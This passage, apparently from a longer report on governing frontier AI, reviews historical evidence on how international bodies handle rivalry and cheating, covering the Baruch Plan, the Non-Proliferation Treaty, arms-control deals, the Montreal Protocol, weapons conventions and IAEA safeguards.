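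The Paris Agreement on climate change is partly like this. Tallberg and colleagues say that states comply well with the national targets they set for themselves, but that these targets together fall short of the agreement's goals.

A simple comparison can also understate an organisation's effect. United Nations peacekeepers, for example, tend to go where peace is most fragile, which makes them look much less useful than they are. Virginia Page Fortna adjusted for the difficulty of each case in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) and found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by more than half.

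A related problem is that states choose which treaties to join. The IMF lets its members decide when to accept an obligation not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. Jana von Stein pointed out in 2005 that the IMF encouraged states to accept only once they were ready to comply. When she adjusted for this, most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had accepted with similar states that had not, and still found an effect. Researchers therefore disagreed about the size of the effect even with good data on one narrow obligation.

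We can't infer from this that treaties work better than Hoffman and colleagues found. If most states that join would have behaved well anyway, studies will overestimate the effect. If the worst offenders join for show, or if governments write treaties mainly about intractable problems, studies will underestimate it. The size of each bias probably differs between fields, which is another reason to be careful about comparing trade with security.

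### Rivalry, cheating and novelty in the data

Statistical studies are most informative about incentive problems, which are common in trade, finance and environmental policy. The relatively good record of trade treaties suggests that committees can handle such problems when members can punish each other repeatedly and with little harm to themselves. If one country raises a tariff, its partner can raise one in return and lower it later. Trade rules also cover thousands of small transactions, so no single violation is a disaster. Under an agreement to restrain frontier AI, members might not be able to punish each other this way, and a single violation might be disastrous.

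Evidence about power contests is much scarcer. The Security Council figures show how rivalry affects the number of decisions, but not whether those decisions made anyone safer. A few good studies examine individual security treaties. For example, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that states that had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the greater willingness of uninterested states to ratify. This is encouraging, but most of those states were not competing for the lead in nuclear technology. The rivalry between the two leading powers is a single case, so statistical methods can reveal little about it.

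Studies of treaty effects also leave out the treaties that rivals failed to conclude. When a consensus rule prevents a treaty, the failure never enters the data, so even a perfect review of existing treaties would miss this part of the critics' case.

These studies cover almost no unprecedented problems. Wars and oil shocks may be urgent, but security and energy committees have dealt with them before. By the time researchers have enough years of data and enough similar cases to study a problem statistically, it is no longer unprecedented. A yearly count of decisions also can't show whether the first useful decision came in time.

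Rare disasters would be hard to study even with perfect records. Suppose a body halves the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The probability of a century without one then rises from 0.37 to 0.61. A safe century would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely if the body worked as if it did nothing, so even a hundred years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the body worked.

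## Historical cases: contests over power

The rivalry between the two leading powers provides too few cases for statistics, but historians can examine each one closely. Their accounts support two readings. Committees of states may fail at contests over power, or they may do fairly well once the main rivals have settled the core of a deal, because a committee can then bring in other states and keep the deal going. If the second reading is right, it matters a great deal who talks to whom before a global AI body convenes.

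### What the Baruch Plan proposed

In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Its twelve members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. The Commission could adopt a report by majority vote, but the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan on 14 June. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946, the text of his speech). It would take control of the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Governments and their citizens could still run research reactors and other less dangerous facilities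 under licence from the authority. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no single country had them all.

International ownership would make inspection easier. Most steps in producing peaceful nuclear fuel are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a nationally run plant would have to guess the operator's intentions. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any plant run by someone else would break the rules, and inspectors would only have to find it.

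Baruch also wanted punishment to be swift and certain. He listed serious offences, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape the penalties. He estimated that a state that seized a plant could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Much of the technical scheme came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a State Department committee and its scientific advisers had produced that March. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) identifies enforcement as one of Baruch's main additions.

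The two sides also disagreed about whether to disarm before or after setting up controls. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that President Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and set up a control system afterwards.

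Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Suppose each government values mutual disarmament at 3, an arms race at 1, and disarming alone at −5. Going first is then worthwhile only if a government thinks the other is at least 75% likely to follow. Neither trusted the other that much in 1946. Small stages would have reduced the risk of each step. Baruch proposed stages, but the Commission never agreed on what they should be.

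### Six months of talks and a 10–0 vote

Gromyko told the Commission in July that his government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. The delegates then turned to technical questions. In October their scientific committee found no reason to think that effective control was technically impossible, though the Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because most of the data came from the Americans.

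The gap had narrowed somewhat by December. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote, without a great-power veto over their daily work. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, was too optimistic in considering the veto over punishments the only major disagreement left. A cable home from the Australian delegation, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), lists two other Soviet objections. Gromyko wanted the control system to be part of the Security Council system, and he still wanted the ban on weapons to come first.

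Baruch pressed for a vote. On 20 December, after Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion, the Commission approved the plan in principle by 10 votes to 0, with Poland abstaining, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946). On 30 December it adopted its full report by the same margin, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Time magazine counted 82 meetings over 28 weeks.

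The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission adopted a second report over Soviet opposition that September, and admitted in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. That summer, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but this did not end the impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly agreed to suspend the talks in November.

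### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Commission is hard to blame. It had twelve members, could outvote any of them, and agreed on a fairly detailed scheme in about six months. Its majority rule made no difference because the scheme needed a treaty, and nobody could make the Soviet Union sign one. Removing the Security Council's veto would not have changed that.

A public forum may have made compromise harder, since the American and Soviet governments were also addressing world opinion. Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, had suggested bringing the Soviet Union into atomic development as soon as possible after the war, but the United States consulted Britain and Canada first. Nobody can know whether an early private approach to Moscow would have worked.

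The plan's design is also open to criticism. Wu argues that American diplomats concentrated on making control effective and gave little attention to what Moscow could accept. The Soviet Union feared that Washington would dominate the authority through a dependable majority, according to a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand. This fear was reasonable, since ten of the Commission's twelve members had just voted for the American plan. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues similarly conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to cement American nuclear dominance.

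The demand to remove the veto was particularly damaging. Punishing a great power for building a bomb would probably have meant war, however the Security Council voted. The Commission's report noted that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, which they could exercise without the Council's permission. In 1948 a US Senate committee wrote that all the great powers would strongly oppose losing their veto over the use of force. Baruch had therefore risked the negotiation for a provision that had little practical value and that the United States would not have accepted for the use of force in general.

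But a better design would probably have failed too, because neither government wanted to go without the bomb while the other might have it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits what both governments did. The Department of Energy's *International Control*, an official American history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, when both countries were still working on their weapons.

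The theory of shifting power predicts much the same result. The Soviet Union expected to have a bomb within a few years, so waiting would improve its bargaining position. A treaty that stopped its programme in 1946 would have made its weakness permanent in exchange for a promise.

### How two co-chairs settled the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Twenty years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has since joined. They negotiated it in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they co-chaired. By then Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons, and neither superpower wanted more countries to get them.

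The main obstacle was West Germany. Washington had been considering a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, and Moscow feared that this would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. The other delegations could do little about it. In late 1966 American and Soviet officials agreed privately that nuclear states would not transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Washington dropped the fleet but could keep its own weapons in Europe under American control. In August 1967 the co-chairs presented identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They filled it in the following January.

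The other members then had some influence. Mexico and others strengthened the provisions on peaceful nuclear technology. States without nuclear weapons also obtained a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith, though not the timetable many wanted. The co-chairs sent their joint draft to the General Assembly without needing unanimous approval in Geneva. After further revisions, the Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It entered into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

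This is weaker support for the second reading than it appears, because the treaty required much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan would have. Both kept their arsenals and could enlarge them, while most of the restrictions fell on other states. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of weapons. On this account, the committee widened a bargain over something both rivals wanted, while their own contest continued outside it.

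Some of the other states saw the treaty itself as a contest over power. India took part in the Geneva talks but refused to sign, objecting that the treaty permanently divided the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty.

### Three failed reviews

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They last succeeded in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), they failed in 2015 because the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 because Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

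In 2026 delegates negotiated for four weeks in New York. The United States insisted on a passage saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities was no longer in the text. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

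Negotiators had already removed most of the difficult passages from the draft, but at least one party still found it unacceptable. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the late draft no longer mentioned Iran's non-compliance or North Korea's nuclear programme, and no longer called directly on Washington and Moscow to negotiate new limits on their arsenals.

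Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock in all three reviews, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Avoiding them might produce a document, but the disagreement seems to extend beyond regional issues. Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section of the draft, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

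People disagree about how much this matters. Viet called a third failure disastrous, but RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry does not consider it a tragedy. The members' obligations remain in force even when they fail to agree on a review. The larger risk is that states gradually stop believing the nuclear powers will meet their obligations, and that some then decide to build nuclear weapons.

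### Deals between two powers

Committees do not seem to have been the main obstacle in contests over power, because Washington and Moscow did not do much better when they negotiated alone. They reached several important agreements that way, but only when both were ready.

| Agreement | Main limit | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977; both sides had been adding warheads to each missile |
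| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Allowed each side two missile-defence sites, later one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START (2010) | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

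Wu reports that one explanation for the delay in opening the SALT talks was that the Soviet Union was reluctant to bargain before reaching parity with the United States. The same reluctance had hurt the Baruch Plan. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and the INF talks lasted six years, including a Soviet walkout.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, something no committee has achieved. The treaty came after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, so part of the credit belongs to him rather than to the two-country format.

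These deals also depended on both governments still wanting them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31, but each ended when one government withdrew. The INF Treaty did not limit China, whose growing missile force was one reason Washington gave for leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has outlasted all four agreements in the table, and it survived North Korea's announced withdrawal in 2003. The comparison favors the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it requires less of the strongest states. Still, it suggests that an agreement with many members can survive losing one, as long as that member isn't indispensable.

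### The long deadlock in Geneva

The Conference on Disarmament has 65 members and works by consensus. It succeeded the committee that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. It has not completed a treaty since 1996, and for most of that time its members have failed to agree even on a programme of work.

In 1996 India blocked a treaty banning all nuclear tests, after the Conference had spent more than two years negotiating it. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the Assembly could not make states ratify the treaty, which enters into force only when 44 named states have done so. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not. The treaty may have helped anyway, as only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests over the next 25 years.

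Since 2009 Pakistan has been the main obstacle to talks on ending the production of material for nuclear bombs. India has larger stocks, so a freeze would leave Pakistan permanently behind. The Soviet Union made the same objection in 1946. Pakistan is a much smaller country, but its rivalry with India has still obstructed the talks, so a global committee has to deal with every rivalry among its members, not only the largest one.

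The consensus rule makes it easy to block talks, but it cannot explain why the Conference stopped producing treaties, because the same rule applied in its productive years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, two years before the Conference finished its treaty banning such weapons. No comparable agreement covers bomb material in South Asia.

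### Vetoes in the Security Council

By one common count, the Soviet Union cast about 80 vetoes in the Security Council's first ten years. Many of them blocked applications to join the United Nations. The United States cast none until 1970, since it usually had the votes to defeat proposals it disliked. It then cast more than 30 between 1976 and 1985. Altogether Moscow has cast well over 100 and Washington more than 80. Britain and France have cast none since 1989.

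The dispute over new members ended in 1955 without a change to the voting rule, when the rivals accepted a package deal that let in 16 countries at once, some friendly to each side. More recent disputes have had no such deal. Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States vetoed six drafts on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025.

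These veto counts are a poor measure of obstruction. Governments often drop a draft when they expect a veto, so there can be deadlock even in a year with no vetoes. And some vetoes stop resolutions that would have achieved nothing or made matters worse.

States that bypass the Council have not clearly done better, judging by the recent attempts Gowan (2025) reviews in *The Twilight of International Peacemaking Institutions?*. In 2023 the United States backed a Kenyan-led force for Haiti in place of UN peacekeepers, but the force lacked money and equipment, partly because it could not use the UN's logistics. By the end of its term, the Biden administration wanted the Council to consider a UN force. In Sudan, a series of African, Saudi, American and European mediators failed to stop the war. Gowan accepts that improvised arrangements are sometimes faster and can avoid political problems inside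 an institution. He chose his examples to illustrate a general decline, so they can't show how often the alternatives fail, but they are a reason not to assume that a deadlocked committee must be worse than whatever replaces it.

### When the strongest member blocks the judges

The United States disabled the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, by blocking the appointment of new judges. The court had been working for more than two decades. American governments of both parties had accused its judges of exceeding their powers. A group of other members that grew to 130 has asked more than 80 times to start filling the vacancies, and the United States has refused every time.

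A country that loses a trade case can now appeal to a court that cannot hear cases, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. In response, the European Union, China and others set up an arrangement in 2020 for hearing appeals among themselves. This restored appeals between the participants, but it does not cover disputes with the United States.

The episode is only partly a power contest. Many of the American complaints were about how judges had interpreted the rules on import duties, and some predate the sharp rivalry with China. But the episode shows that delegation lasts only as long as the strongest members tolerate it, even when the founders wrote rules to prevent a losing state from blocking judgments.

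### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest existing case to arms control for AI. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, though not all of them use AI. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

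The talks made some progress before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

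The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure. Delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They agreed that the expert group would develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

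Both are right in a way. After twelve years the parties have moved from discussion to drafting, but any one of them can still prevent the result from binding anyone. Armies are already using weapons with autonomous features, so every two-year extension gives governments more to lose from a ban.

The split also complicates the second reading, because Washington and Moscow were on the same side in Geneva and agreed on keeping their freedom of action. Agreement between rivals helps a committee only if they agree to restrain themselves, or at least to restrain others.

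InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a new process outside the existing framework. States did this for landmines after the same convention produced only partial restrictions in 1996. Canada led separate talks, and 122 states signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared Russia. A club can agree quickly on a demanding rule, but its members may abandon it if a rival outside the club starts to look dangerous.

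### Which reading fits better

The claim that committees fail at power contests is too broad, because committees that included rival superpowers produced both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The second reading, that the outcome depends on whether the rivals agree, explains more of the record. But it could easily become circular if we infer from a committee's success or failure whether the rivals had agreed. A real test needs evidence of their agreement from before the committee's result is known.

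In several cases, a few powerful states reached a deal before the wider treaty. American and Soviet officials settled the central clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty about 18 months before it opened for signature, and they reached their own chemical weapons deal two years before the wider convention. In 1963, after years of broader talks had stalled, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a ban on all but underground nuclear tests. Leaving out underground tests made agreement easier because the three countries could not agree on inspections for them. More than 100 states later signed the treaty.

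The 1996 test-ban treaty shows that a deal among the leading powers isn't always enough. All five recognised nuclear powers signed it, but India could still stop the Conference on Disarmament from adopting it. Under a consensus rule, any member with a serious rivalry of its own must also agree. A committee needs fewer states to agree if it can send its text to a vote elsewhere, as the co-chairs did in 1968.

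It is less clear whether a committee helps rivals reach the first agreement. The Geneva committee gave American and Soviet diplomats a regular place to meet, and non-aligned states kept pressing them for a treaty. But the same governments reached SALT I and the INF Treaty without such a committee. In the Baruch case, neither government had an interest in restraint, and 82 committee meetings in half a year didn't create one.

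Committees have been better at preserving agreements than at updating them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still binds its members after three failed reviews. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals has expired, and in 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members could not agree even to ask the two countries to negotiate a replacement.

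## Historical cases: the incentive to cheat or free-ride

Even when every state wants joint restraint, an agreement can break down because cheating goes undetected or because it is detected but remains profitable. Better inspections help only with detection. Governments have used trade bans, money and sanctions to try to make cheating unprofitable, with very uneven results.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

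Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Each country's emissions harmed everyone, so each had a reason to let the others make the cuts. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade.

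The Montreal Protocol made it costly to stay out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join therefore lost suppliers and customers, and a chemical company gained little by moving its factory there. A non-member could be exempted from the ban if it proved that it was following the Protocol's limits.

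Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 3, and that losing all its foreign trade in CFCs and related products would cost it 6. Joining is then cheaper than staying out only if members account for more than half of that trade. Outsiders do worse each time another country joins, whereas in the example of the well they did better. The difficulty is getting past the halfway point, so the drafters delayed the Protocol's start until at least 11 states with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

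India and China still refused to join. They used few CFCs but expected to sell many refrigerators. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer states the extra cost of switching to substitutes. In the example, if the fund pays half the cost of switching, joining becomes cheaper than staying out once members account for a quarter of the trade. Poorer states also got ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

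Panels of experts report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals have workable substitutes. Many of the technical experts come from industry, so a company that claims it has no alternative has to convince engineers who may already have found one.

Members can act on these reports fairly quickly. If they cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on any chemical the Protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, as long as it includes most of the richer states voting and most of the poorer ones. The change binds every member about six months later, without ratification. This is pooling, although in practice members have adopted these adjustments by consensus. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By 1992 the members had replaced the plan to halve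 CFCs with a plan for rich countries to stop producing them by 1996.

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol. The United Nations Environment Programme reports that governments have phased out nearly 99% of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Some members of the Montreal Protocol broke its rules. In the mid-1990s Russia admitted that it would miss its deadline to stop making CFCs. The other members limited its exports, donors paid it to close its plants, and it stopped production in 2000. In 2018 atmospheric scientists using data from air-monitoring stations reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, so it took about six years to catch the cheating. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern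 China. Emissions fell again after the reports came out and Chinese authorities cracked down.

### Would CFCs have disappeared anyway?

Sceptics object that the problem was easy, because substitutes were cheap and a few companies made most of the CFCs. The American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States made the cuts alone. A government that believes such figures has no incentive to cheat. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early cuts looked largely voluntary, because many countries had reduced their emissions sooner and further than the Protocol required.

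This objection is mostly right about the richest countries, but less convincing about India and China, which joined only after the members offered money. It also overlooks how the prospect of a treaty helped to make compliance cheap by encouraging work on substitutes. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when it expected no regulation and therefore no market. It resumed the work in 1986 and announced in March 1988, six months after the Montreal conference, that it would stop making CFCs.

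The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that trade restrictions and payments can bring reluctant states into an agreement when the leading states already want restraint, but weak evidence that they would work for a technology the leading states would lose a lot by giving up.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons. It has 189 parties but no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

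Inspection would have been difficult because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment, and a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one within days. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it had less to lose from a treaty that nobody could check.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 with detailed evidence, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years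 after the convention took effect.

This was mainly a failure to detect, since nobody had the right to visit the laboratories. Even with better evidence, enforcement would probably have failed, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any response by the Security Council. When Britain and the United States got good evidence, they raised it with Moscow in private.

In 1995 the parties began negotiating by consensus on a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing commercial secrets and its own research on defence against biological attack, and the negotiations collapsed. The objection had some merit, because an ineffective inspection can give a cheat a clean record. But the parties were left with no inspections and have never agreed on a replacement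 for the protocol.

They are now trying again, more modestly. A working group has four years to recommend improvements in seven areas, including verification, to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session it had five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a system for reviewing new science but remained deeply divided over transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some want easier access, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme.

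### A weapons ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch, and inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. Their job is easier than a biological inspector's would be, because a militarily useful stock of chemical weapons weighs many tonnes.

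Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Russia missed the 2012 deadline by five years and the United States by eleven, but the other members tolerated the delays because inspectors could see that the work was continuing.

Any OPCW member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The organization's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, a rule similar to the reverse consensus that protects WTO rulings. No member has ever demanded such an inspection. Governments may fear that finding nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

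Syria was a much harder test. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan to disarm Syria. Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW and the United Nations carried out the plan during a civil war, and the last of the declared chemicals left the country by June 2014.

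Syria had not given up everything. Inspectors found gaps in its declaration, and investigators for the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for another sarin attack, which killed more than 80 people in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. It had no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted 82 to 24 in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Majority voting kept the investigation going, but the Syrian government had little reason to fear the punishment it produced. Inspectors got wider access only after rebels overthrew that government in December 2024.

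The chemical convention has clearly done better than the biological one. Inspectors probably deserve some of the credit, but governments negotiated the chemical treaty as the Cold War was ending, and the nuclear powers had little military use for chemical weapons. The figure of 72,000 tonnes covers only what states declared. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed and Russia has never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

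### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed inspection system of any global body. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year, at over 1,400 facilities.

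A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Each facility then keeps accounts of its material. Opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments should equal closing stock, and any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check the accounts by counting and weighing items, taking samples, and comparing records from different facilities. They also leave cameras and seals in place so they can tell whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

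Accounting for nuclear material works well unless the stocks are very large. The IAEA assumes that a state needs about 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1% could lose track of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without anyone doing anything wrong. This is partly why inspectors rely on cameras and seals.

If a state doesn't resolve a problem that inspectors find, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can find the state in non-compliance by majority vote. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board then "shall report" the finding to the Security Council, although ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board has considerable discretion over when to do so. A binding response from the Council needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto. The Board can itself cut off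 technical assistance, and the IAEA's full membership can suspend a state's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. But either penalty is unlikely to stop a government that is willing to risk war for a bomb.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited its main nuclear site about twice a year and found nothing wrong, because they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site and elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also planned to take the uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a bomb before the inspectors could respond. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to give inspectors much wider access.

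The members responded sensibly to this failure to detect. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state provides information about almost all its nuclear activities, from uranium mines to research, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take dust samples that reveal traces of undeclared work. But the protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 states have accepted it, some of the states that worry inspectors most have not.

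An accurate inspection may not be enough to prevent a war either. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and later searches found that the IAEA had been right.

IAEA inspectors succeeded in finding evidence that North Korea had understated its plutonium production. When North Korea let them in in 1992, it said it had extracted plutonium only once, about 90 grams. Their samples indicated that it had done so several times and probably had more. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to comply.

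Most of the enforcement that followed came from outside the institution. In 1994 the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme and both sides abandoned the deal. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test, 13 years after the Board's first report. Other states had more than a decade's warning, so faster detection would not have helped.

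### Iran before and after the bombing

Iran's case includes one of the few periods when detection and enforcement worked together. After an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, inspectors investigated for years, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and intensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Russia and China supported both the sanctions and the deal. But the deal came nine years after the Board's report, and in that time Iran installed thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

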